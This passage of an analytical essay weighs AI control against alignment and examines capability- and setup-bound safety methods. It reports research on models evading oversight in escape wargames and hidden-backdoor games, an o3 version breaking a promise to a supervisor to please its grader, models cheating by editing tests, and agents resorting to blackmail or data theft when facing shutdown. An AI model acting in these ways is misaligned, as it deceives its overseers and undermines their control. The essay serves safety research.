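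AI control may also help produce alignment. Carlsmith hopes for AIs in a "sweet spot", too weak to overpower humanity given the precautions against them but capable enough to make people much better at dealing with the problem. Developers would use restrictions to get research safely from these systems, then use that research to learn how to give later systems good motives. He thinks heavy reliance on option control should be temporary, and that motivation control has to be a mature science by the time anyone builds a superintelligence.

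The main counterargument is that AI control leaves the cause of misbehavior in place. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had temporarily taken offline an internal model that had been getting around its instructions and restrictions to finish its tasks, so that it could build new safeguards. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised the company and called AI control "a fine defense-in-depth strategy". But he did not consider it a medium- or long-term solution to keep catching such models in the act while they get better at evading restrictions. A developer can make progress by treating each incident as a clue to the underlying fault, but Zvi wrote that one that only patches each incident is "sitting on a time bomb".

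AI control also weakens as systems grow more capable, because they can find strategies that people neither foresee nor recognise. Its defenders accept this. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, a participant quotes Redwood as expecting that nobody will be able to keep wildly superintelligent AIs safe without alignment or some other method that looks inside the system. Shlegeris says in the same discussion that AI control "isn't a complete game plan and doesn't claim to be".

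If AI control is only for early systems, its value depends on what developers get from those systems in the meantime, and Wentworth expects that to be very little. He thinks deliberate scheming by early AIs accounts for a small part of the danger. A larger part, in his view, comes from AIs whose alignment research looks good but is wrong. People can check a mathematical proof, but they have no comparable way to check a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Where checking is hard, training tends to reward whatever convinces the graders, even when the graders are wrong. Restrictions can stop an AI from sabotaging its research, but they don't fix research that is simply bad. A developer that believed such research might build a superintelligence it couldn't handle.

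Shlegeris called this a reasonable account of the limitations but did not change his mind. He thinks that stopping early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research is valuable enough to deserve a substantial share of all safety research, and he found Wentworth's case for giving it less than about 20% very unconvincing. He considers getting good research from AIs that are not scheming a separate problem that other people should also work on. About eight months later, Wentworth said they had identified their disagreement, which was over how likely early AIs are to scheme and how easily developers could fix it, but that neither had fully argued the point.

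One commenter tried to settle the matter with a small model in which humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the early AIs and then a 1% chance of surviving superintelligence, or 0.9% overall. The commenter assumed that a billion dollars spent on either problem adds one unit of log-odds, which multiplies the odds of surviving that stage by about 2.7. A billion spent on AI control then raises the overall chance of survival from 0.90% to 0.96%, while a billion spent on alignment raises it to about 2.4%. The commenter concluded that both were well worth the money. That may be so, but the gain from alignment is about 25 times as large, so the model fits Wentworth's priorities better than the commenter thought. Splitting the danger more evenly between the two stages would favour AI control more, so the answer again depends on an estimate that nobody has established.

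Another critic in the discussion argued that developers would use their controlled AIs to speed up work on superintelligence at least as much as work on alignment, so alignment would never catch up unless there was also a pause. Shlegeris answered that the same objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options at that stage, though he admitted that it might still be right. Another commenter feared that AI control would prevent small disasters that might alarm people into taking alignment seriously, but conceded that much current alignment work has the same drawback.

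A critic also objected on moral grounds, calling the prospect of a vast system for watching and exploiting misaligned AIs a potential horror. A defender replied that the techniques actually being studied do not obviously wrong AIs, unless it is wrong to frustrate their wish to take over. That is a fair reply about the techniques, but it leaves open whether AIs would have other interests that such a system ignores.

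AI control seems to be a partial solution for systems weak enough to contain, because it lets a developer use them without serious harm, which is a large part of what people wanted from a solution. It is much less certain that control is also a step towards alignment. That would require the controlled systems to produce research that people can check, and the developer to learn from it before building a system it can't contain.

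### OpenAI's use of both

OpenAI's practice in 2026 suggests how a developer behaves when it trusts neither alignment nor its restrictions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes three safeguards with different purposes that OpenAI listed in August: alignment makes harmful actions less likely, security limits what a system can reach, and monitoring helps staff respond when something goes wrong.

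OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the balance between alignment and other safeguards shifts over a model's life. During research and training, OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitoring, because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It also trains its frontier models without live access to the internet. A model must then pass one safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before outside customers can use it. As the model gains access to more of the world, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on protections built into the surrounding system.

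OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack in July that sandboxes were not enough by themselves, and it rebuilt its research systems with several layers of isolation. A research model in training still got limited access to the internet on 20 September, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

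The restrictions also have to loosen for the model to be of much use. IT之家 reports that OpenAI employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. So OpenAI can rely on restrictions while it knows least about a model's motives, but it has to rely more on those motives when the model can do more damage. If the evidence for alignment isn't good by then, the sandbox's earlier success doesn't make up for it. The sandbox also no longer restricts a model that runs outside OpenAI's systems.

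Using several safeguards is sensible, but they provide less protection if they tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose that alignment and monitoring each fail in 5% of dangerous situations, and that harm occurs only when both fail. If the failures are unrelated, harm occurs in one dangerous situation in 400. If both always fail in the same situations, harm occurs in one in 20.

A training run that goes wrong could damage alignment and monitoring at once, because a model's motives and what it reveals in its written reasoning both depend partly on its training. OpenAI notes that monitoring works better when a model's written reasoning reveals an intention to cheat than when it leaves that intention out. OpenAI says it evaluates how easy its models are to monitor during training and again before deployment, and judges at each stage whether the protections are sufficient in combination.

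## Solutions that hold only up to a capability level

Protections that are good enough for one model may fail with the next, more capable one. AI control works only on systems weak enough to contain. Many alignment methods probably have a capability limit too, because they rely on people or weaker AI systems to judge what a system does.

A capability-bounded solution is a method that makes systems safe as long as their capability stays below some level. It is a class claim in which capability defines the class. With c(s) for the capability of a system s and L for the limit, the earlier notation gives

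∃m ∀s (c(s) ≤ L → Safe(m(s)))

Nobody knows L in advance. A developer knows only the validated level, the highest capability level at which it has tested the method and found that it works. L could be just above that level or far above it. Google DeepMind's safety plan explicitly stops at the level of the top 1% of skilled adults. A developer can also have a bounded solution without realising it, because it has had no stronger model to test the method on.

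### Why a method may stop working

A hypothetical company trains a programming agent. Reviewers score the agent's work, rules and permissions govern what it may do, and most training tasks are short enough for a reviewer to check properly. This setup works well with the company's current model.

With a much more capable model, the reviewers may no longer be able to tell good work from bad. They don't have to miss everything for this to cause trouble. Suppose that a shortcut, such as skipping a safety check, gains the agent 1 point if the reviewer misses it and costs 3 points if the reviewer notices. If the reviewer notices with probability d, the shortcut pays on average when

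(1 − d) × 1 > d × 3,

which means when d is below 25%. As long as reviewers notice 90% of the shortcuts, or 50%, or even 30%, training teaches the agent to avoid them. At 20%, the same training teaches the agent to take them. So a method can work on several generations of models while the reviewers slowly fall behind, and then start to do the opposite of what the company wanted. The company may not see this coming, because it can't count the shortcuts that its reviewers miss.

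The agent may also gain options that the company didn't foresee. The company might let its agent use the internet because the agent is very bad at breaking into other people's computers. The same permission becomes much more dangerous once the agent is good at it. To react in time, the company needs a test for the new ability before it appears, but new abilities often come as a surprise. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects new capabilities in the next range of models, but the company doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

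Finally, good behaviour learned on easy tasks may not carry over to hard ones. In a short program with thorough tests, an agent whose goal is to repair the program and an agent whose goal is to make the tests pass will do the same thing. Both get full marks, so more training on short programs doesn't change either. In a huge program with patchy tests, the second agent can pass the tests without fixing the fault. Carlsmith's problem of generalisation without room for mistakes is the extreme case, in which the hard task is a real chance to take over.

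These failures make one another worse. If reviewers could still judge the work on huge programs, they would notice the bad repairs, and the company could train the agent on those cases too. But the failures can begin at different levels of capability because they can depend on different skills. The permissions fail once the agent becomes a good hacker, which may happen before or after its programs become too complicated for reviewers to follow. The whole method is safe only below the level of capability at which its first part fails.

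### How often a weaker overseer succeeds

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight weakens as a system's capability grows relative to its overseer's. They treat oversight as a game in which a Guard supervises and a Houdini, usually the stronger player, tries to defeat the supervision. Language models played both roles in four games. The last column of the table gives the Guard's estimated chance of success when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability.

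| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one hidden killer through discussion and votes | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge hears two debaters argue opposite sides and picks the right answer | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a flaw that the Houdini has hidden in a program | Houdinis improve a lot, Guards hardly at all | 10.0% |
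| Wargames | A monitor tries to prevent an AI's escape in a role-played story | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

The points are Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Houdini's rating is higher than the Guard's by some gap, the Guard's chance of winning is

success = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)).

With a gap of 0, the Guard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. With a gap of 200, 10^0.5 is about 3.16, so the chance is 1/(1 + 3.16), or about 24%. With a gap of 400, it is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%.

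Three of the measured figures are fairly close to 9%, but that is partly luck. The formula uses the gap in skill at the particular game, whereas the 400 points in the table are a gap in general ability. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models. They worked out separate ratings for each model as a Guard and as a Houdini in each game, and fitted lines to show how these skills rise with general ability. A general gap of 400 equals a game gap of 400 only if the game favours neither side and both skills rise point for point with general ability, and none of the four games meets both conditions.

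Debate is the furthest from the formula, with a success rate of 51.7%. A judge guessing at random would be right half the time, so this rate gives little reason for optimism about oversight. The trend is more encouraging on questions about common misconceptions, where better models were better judges but not more persuasive debaters. On another set of questions, though, judges hardly improved either.

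Oversight can also be done in several steps, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. In an even game, two steps of 200 points succeed about 6% of the time (24% of 24%), which is worse than the 9% for a single step of 400. If the game gives the Guard a head start of 400 points, a single step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps succeed about 58% of the time (76% of 76%). Splitting the gap into steps therefore helps when the game favours the Guard, but can hurt when it doesn't.

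Some tasks may have no limit of this kind. In the model that Engels and colleagues use, skill at a task stops rising once a player has mastered it. They tested this with a counting game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who gets to 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose, however intelligent the opponent is. A Guard that has mastered such a task can supervise a Houdini of any strength. Checking a formal mathematical proof is similar, since a simple program can check a proof that no human could have found. A plan for aligning a superintelligence can't be checked this way, which was Wentworth's complaint about AI-written alignment research.

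I wouldn't be right to read the percentages as forecasts for real systems, and the study doesn't offer them as such.

The models in the experiments covered a range of only 274 points, so the results for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they played the Houdini because a prompt told them to. Engels and colleagues tested single steps and calculated the rest. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis more often produced a hidden flaw that worked, but a working flaw was no more likely to get past the Guard. The finding that oversight weakens at very different rates in different tasks is sounder, and it suggests that one method could have a low limit for reviewing code and a much higher one for judging debates.

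### Weak teachers and strong students

An overseer also has to train the system, and a weak overseer will make mistakes when marking the system's answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this by training strong models on the answers of weaker ones, which stood in for human supervisors of a future superhuman system. The strong models sometimes did better than the answers they had learned from. This was encouraging because it suggested that a system need not be limited to its overseer's ability.

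*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, for one type of task and under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.22, while a student that copies its teacher perfectly gains nothing. It also traces the main limits to the teacher and the training objective. The teacher has to perform well on new cases and its confidence has to roughly match its accuracy, and the developer has to stop training before the student learns the teacher's mistakes too.

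So a weak teacher can raise the limit of a method, but the limit still depends on how good the teacher is. On tasks that the teacher doesn't understand at all, the student can learn little from its marks. The theory deals with whether the student's answers are accurate. It doesn't cover the case that matters most for the control problem, in which the student knows the right answer but has a reason to give a different one.

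### What "level" means

A bound is useful only if people can tell whether a system is above or below it. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest quantity to count. When Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, it called 10^26 operations a starting point for regulation.

Compute is a poor measure of capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of training, has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, although compute is still perhaps the most important resource for research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于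 10²⁶ FLOPs*, his colleague Sam McCandlish thinks a regulatory threshold of 10^26 can miss highly capable models, and Anthropic now recommends 10^25.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. If a developer had shown its method to be safe "up to 10^26 operations", that limit would, two years later, include models that once would have needed 36 times as much compute. The estimate depends on separating the effects of better algorithms and more compute, which usually occur together. Epoch AI, where several of the researchers work, does this by comparing the trend in capabilities with data on how much compute each model used.

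Anthropic's internal data also suggests this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the data in autumn 2026 and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. Its best guess was that AI itself was speeding up the work.

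Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. Loss reflects gains from better algorithms as well as from more compute. On OpenAI's own test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerge below 0.8. But loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan compared it with a capability index based on test results, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

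| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki concedes the point about later training and adds that companies use different test data and that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Near that minimum, a small fall in loss would mean a large jump in ability.

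Test results are closer to what people care about, since they measure what a finished model can do. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve,

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models had been gaining about 0.55 a year. If that pace had continued without speeding up, a developer that kept using a method for two years after validating it would have applied it to models about 1.10 above the ones it was tested on, slightly more than the 1.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

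Ho and colleagues say that no single number fully captures capability. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while some Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. So if a solution depends on reviewers being able to follow the model's code, two models with the same overall score can be on opposite sides of its capability limit.

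Capability is also hardest to measure in frontier models, where developers most need to measure it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how METR tries to measure a model's capability by the length of the programming tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a human. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was 12 hours, but the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its abilities.

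A developer would do better to state the limit in terms of the abilities that could defeat its method. "Safe while expert reviewers can find at least 90% of the faults we plant in its code" is more useful than "safe up to 2.65", because it states the assumption the method depends on and other people can test it. The developer still has to test the finished system, including its tools and later training, because two models with the same loss can have very different abilities, as o1 and GPT-4o do. Kaplan similarly recommends that limits on AI development combine capability benchmarks with direct tests of whether models can get around monitoring, and with other checks such as auditors inside the companies. A list of abilities will never be complete, though, and an overall score may give some warning of an ability that nobody thought to list.

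### The case against a fixed ceiling

More capable models often understand instructions better and make fewer careless mistakes. Some methods, such as training a model to follow a written constitution, also need a model that can understand the text. Kaplan points to Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behaviour, which IT之家 also reports. Lower scores are better, and from the smallest model to the largest they fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is a modest improvement across four models from one company, and Kaplan warns that the models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the result. Still, if alignment simply got worse as models grew, one would expect the scores to rise.

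Overseers can improve too. In three of the four games that Engels and colleagues studied, general ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini. If a method depends on the gap between the overseer and the system, its limit rises whenever the developer gets a better overseer it can trust. Kaplan accepts that stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, but thinks developers can still catch some kinds of misconduct if they make their monitoring models stronger in proportion. However, developers may not be able to trust a stronger monitor, because it is itself a more capable AI system and may be past the limit of the method used to make it safe.

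Developers also revise their methods with each generation, and don't expect the techniques of 2026 to align every later system unchanged. Shah and colleagues rely on this continued revision when they assume that capabilities will grow gradually. On this view, the capability level at which a method has been validated marks how far the work has progressed, and a failure at the next level is a reason to fix the method.

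How reassuring this is depends on whether the repairs keep up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of 0.76, and Pachocki expects more surprises at 0.70. That drop would take nearly three years at the old rate, but takes less than five months at the new one. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but doubts that this work will keep pace if pretraining speeds up as much as it could. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than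 expected.

Even a good record of repairs can run out. Engels and colleagues give a formula for a developer that faces the same chance p of losing control each time it moves to a new generation. The number of generations until the total chance of failure reaches one half is

ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p).

If p is 10%, that is between six and seven generations, or a little over three years with a new generation every six months. If p is 1%, it is about 69 generations, or more than 34 years. The case for revising methods as one goes is therefore weak unless each revision is very reliable. Nobody has yet measured p for a real system.

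## Solutions that hold only for one training setup

A control method may work only because of the base model its developer started from, the data used in training and the behaviour that was rewarded. It may therefore fail for an adopter that did these things differently, even if the adopter's models are much weaker than the original developer's and so well within the method's capability limits.

A setup-bound solution is a method that makes systems safe as long as they come from one training setup, or from a narrow range of setups. If T is the set of setups for which the method works, the claim is

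∃m ∀s (s ∈ T → Safe(m(s))).

As with a capability limit, the developer doesn't know T in advance. It knows only which setups it has tried, usually a few variants of its own. Success at one capability level is at least some evidence about lower levels, but training setups have no order that would support a similar inference. A method that works on two companies' models may still fail on a third company's, or on the developer's own next model if the data or rewards change.

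### What a method can depend on

The base model matters because reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour the model already shows occasionally. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* predicts which patterns of thinking an AI will end up with from how far each pattern leads to behaviour that training reinforces and how likely the pattern was to begin with. Two developers who give identical rewards could therefore get different systems if they start from different base models.

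Suppose training keeps a model's successful attempts and discards the rest. Attempts where the model thinks about how to please its grader succeed 60% of the time, and other attempts succeed 50% of the time. Each round of training then multiplies the odds that the model thinks this way by 1.2, and ten rounds multiply them by about 6.2. A model that starts out doing this in 1% of its attempts ends at about 6%, while one that starts at 20% ends at about 61%. The developer of the first model might sincerely tell others that the rewards are harmless.

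Biologists describe selection of this kind with the Price equation,

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + transmission.

Here z is how strongly an attempt shows the trait, w is how much weight training gives the attempt, w̄ is the average weight, and transmission covers changes that don't come from selection. In the example, the first term adds 3.1 percentage points in the first round for the 20% model but 0.2 points for the 1% model. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on patterns of activity inside a language model during training on school mathematics problems. A pattern's initial correlation with reward predicted whether it would grow or shrink. The size and course of the change varied between patterns, so a developer who knows the direction still can't predict how large the change will be.

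A model's earlier training can also change what it learns next. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter* describes an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues in the Anthropic Fellows Program. They started with two identical models and trained each on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One model's documents attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other's to affordability. Both models were then trained on the same preferences. The first went on to take pro-American positions on policy, while the second came to prefer accessible products in fields such as art and fashion. So an adopter that receives only a developer's examples of good behaviour could train a model that learns something different from them. The order of the stages matters here too, since the explanations came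 before the examples.

Reward signals can have unintended effects. OpenAI rewarded one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, "Nerdy", for its style, and unknowingly gave especially high scores to metaphors involving creatures. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem*, mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, and users found that a later coding model called software bugs gremlins. The goblins were harmless and easy to spot, but a reward could also have a good side effect that nobody notices. A developer that doesn't know about the effect won't include that reward when it describes its method.

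There is less evidence about architecture alone, because models from different companies also differ in many other ways. Architecture should matter most for methods that act directly on a network's inner workings, including interpretability tools that researchers fit to one model. One such method is activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) found that steering held up fairly well on a Llama model and a Gemma model when users tried to talk the model out of its assigned personality, but did poorly on a Qwen model.

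Some of what makes a method work may be known only to the staff who use it. *Lecture 13* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook, quotes Anthropic as saying that its character training "relies on human researchers closely checking how each trait changes the model’s behavior". A written recipe can include that check, but experienced staff can't easily write down everything they look for. Maiya and colleagues published their code, data and models, but they too had revised the wording of their instructions after seeing how early models turned out. Someone with a different model would have to make those judgements again.

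### Data that means more to one model than to another

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a form of dependence on the base model that they called subliminal learning. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says it is the cat, although it has never seen the word in this training. According to Maiya and colleagues' summary of the finding, such traits carry over when teacher and student derive from the same pretrained model.

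This suggests one way a method could fail to transfer to another developer's model. Developers often use their own models to write training data. If some of the benefit came from signals that affect only models with the same origin, a developer who trained a different model on the same data would get only the benefit of the visible content. Nobody has shown that any alignment method works like this. The same dependence could also protect that developer, because hidden bad traits in the data would be less likely to carry over.

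Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile even when the base model is the same. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The preference for cats passed most strongly with small additions and the preference for eagles with larger ones, while the preference for dolphins didn't pass. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, the effect disappeared. They also found the effect in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

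The instructions at the start of a conversation mattered even more. In one test, a Qwen model was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, under an instruction that called the Qwen model ChatGPT. It then mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals when given the same instruction, but in only 0.9% when the instruction called it Qwen, well below the 8.9% it showed before this training. Testing it only under the Qwen instruction would have missed the preference it had learned.

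The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its evidence. Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning most reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could study it only in open-weight models. The details still matter to a developer that wants to pass on a method, because an adopter could use the right base model and data and still lose the effect by choosing a different LoRA size or opening instruction.

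### How reinforcement learning changes a model's response to training

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to care about its grader, and the strength of this effect seems to vary a lot between setups. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single training run without safety training. A model that wants to please its grader can look just like one that wants to do what its developers intended, so the researchers changed what the model believed the grader and the developers wanted.

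Researchers made two copies of one version of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then got a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

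| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed whatever it believed the grader wanted, sometimes while noting in its written reasoning that the leadership wanted something else. The same trend appeared in purely stylistic choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model favored the grader's preference more as training progressed, while the outcomes of conflicts between other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed little.

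The evidence comes from one run of one family of models, and other evidence suggests that setups differ. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. When the models chose between two ways of building lists in code, the grader's pull on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 percentage points before it learned to cheat to 86 afterward, while the pull on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 rose only from 2 to 15. The invented documents were about OpenAI, so they may be less relevant to Kimi, but the researchers used the same documents before and after, so this can't easily explain the whole difference between the two increases.

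In December 2026, a researcher writing as vigji tried to repeat the o3 result in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* The test used Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo may not have the problem, as it probably had far less reinforcement learning than o3. The test may also not have suited the model, since Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their procedure many times before it worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret. In either case, outsiders can't test a fix on a model that doesn't show the problem.

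The variety of the training tasks probably matters as well. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Suppose a developer spreads 10,000 updates evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced by at most 100 updates, while the habit of asking what the grader wants can be reinforced by all 10,000. With a single kind of task, the trick could gain as much as the habit. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, and adds that enough variety can make reward-seeking win even if it was very rare to begin with. An adopter could therefore copy the solving developer's base model exactly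 and still get a different result because it trains on a wider range of tasks.

If the adopter's model already aims mostly to satisfy its grader, an alignment method that rewards good conduct may teach it only that graders now reward good conduct. Højmark and colleagues point out that more varied examples may not help, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well as an aligned one. The adopter's model could then match the test scores of the developer that solved the problem, but behave well for a different reason.

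How much cheating affects the rest of a model's behaviour also varies. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that rewarding a model for unintended behaviour, such as cheating on its tasks, can make it misbehave in unrelated situations. One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as a rule-breaker. Højmark and colleagues say that this partly helps, but that the model can still generalise badly. They cite 2026 work by Dubiński and others, in which common remedies could hide the misalignment until something in the context triggered it.

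Anthropic saw a narrower pattern in August 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of them impossible or easy to cheat on. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated readily, but it was no worse than the ordinary model when a user asked for help with a terrorist plot or urged it to escape. It did misbehave in these ways when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible to it. The usual safety tests alone would have missed this, so an adopter also needs tests that suit the way faults spread in its own models.

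### Methods that have worked on several models

Maiya and colleagues provide fairly good evidence that one kind of training can work across different models. They used the same method to give 11 personalities to models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. For each personality, they wrote a small "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. A larger model answered questions in that character, and the model in training was trained to favor those answers over its own. The newly trained model then wrote 12,000 reflections and conversations with itself in its new character, and was trained on them.

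The researchers had each model choose between pairs of traits from a list of about 150 and inferred from its choices which traits it preferred to show. The three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before the training and 0.87 after training on a "loving" constitution. The training also made the personalities hard to dislodge. The table shows how reliably, on a scale with a maximum of 1, a classifier recognised the personality when the model continued a conversation that its untrained version had begun. The last column gives the change in score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, for models that the researchers had trained on a deliberately malicious personality.

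| Model | In character after the first stage | In character after both stages | Change on MMLU with the malicious personality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | −13.5 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | −0.6 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | −3.8 points |

The character carried over, but the side effects varied widely between models. Llama did much worse on the test, possibly because the malicious constitution included an instruction to give subtly misleading information, yet the same text hardly affected Qwen.

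This success is limited evidence. All the models are small, with fewer than ten billion parameters. They learned from the same larger model, which also judged their traits, so some of the agreement may come from the shared teacher and judge. Above all, the study measured personality, and a model can be reliably warm in conversation without being safe when it has access to a company's servers.

Li's team ran a test more closely related to safety on two of Alibaba's Qwen models. In their scenarios, an AI agent learns that it is about to be shut down and can resort to blackmail, espionage or stealing data. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, the team added a stage that trained the model on documents about its intended values and the reasons for them. The average rate of misbehaviour fell from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B. The team also tried OpenAI's method, deliberative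 alignment, which cut the rate to 14% in Qwen3-32B but only to 48% in Qwen2.5-32B.

When Li's team applied OpenAI's method to two models from another company, it removed about three quarters of the misbehaviour in one and less than a third in the other, though the models were about the same size. Li's team had more reason to perfect its own method than OpenAI's, so OpenAI's staff might have got better results. But anyone else adopting the method would be in much the same position as Li's team, because they wouldn't have invented it either. The new stage that Li's team developed did well on both models, but the team had not tested whether the effect survives reinforcement learning, and the scenarios covered only one kind of misalignment.

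Such evidence is scarce among the leading developers. OpenAI has reported that a small amount of reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved a model on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including some in fields that the training didn't cover. Anthropic relies more on a written constitution and on explaining its principles to the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* notes that nobody has compared the two approaches directly. Each company knows that its approach does some good on its own models, but that is little evidence about whether it would help on the other company's models.

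### Copying, adapting and rebuilding

"Portable" can mean three different things, and a solving developer should say which one it means.

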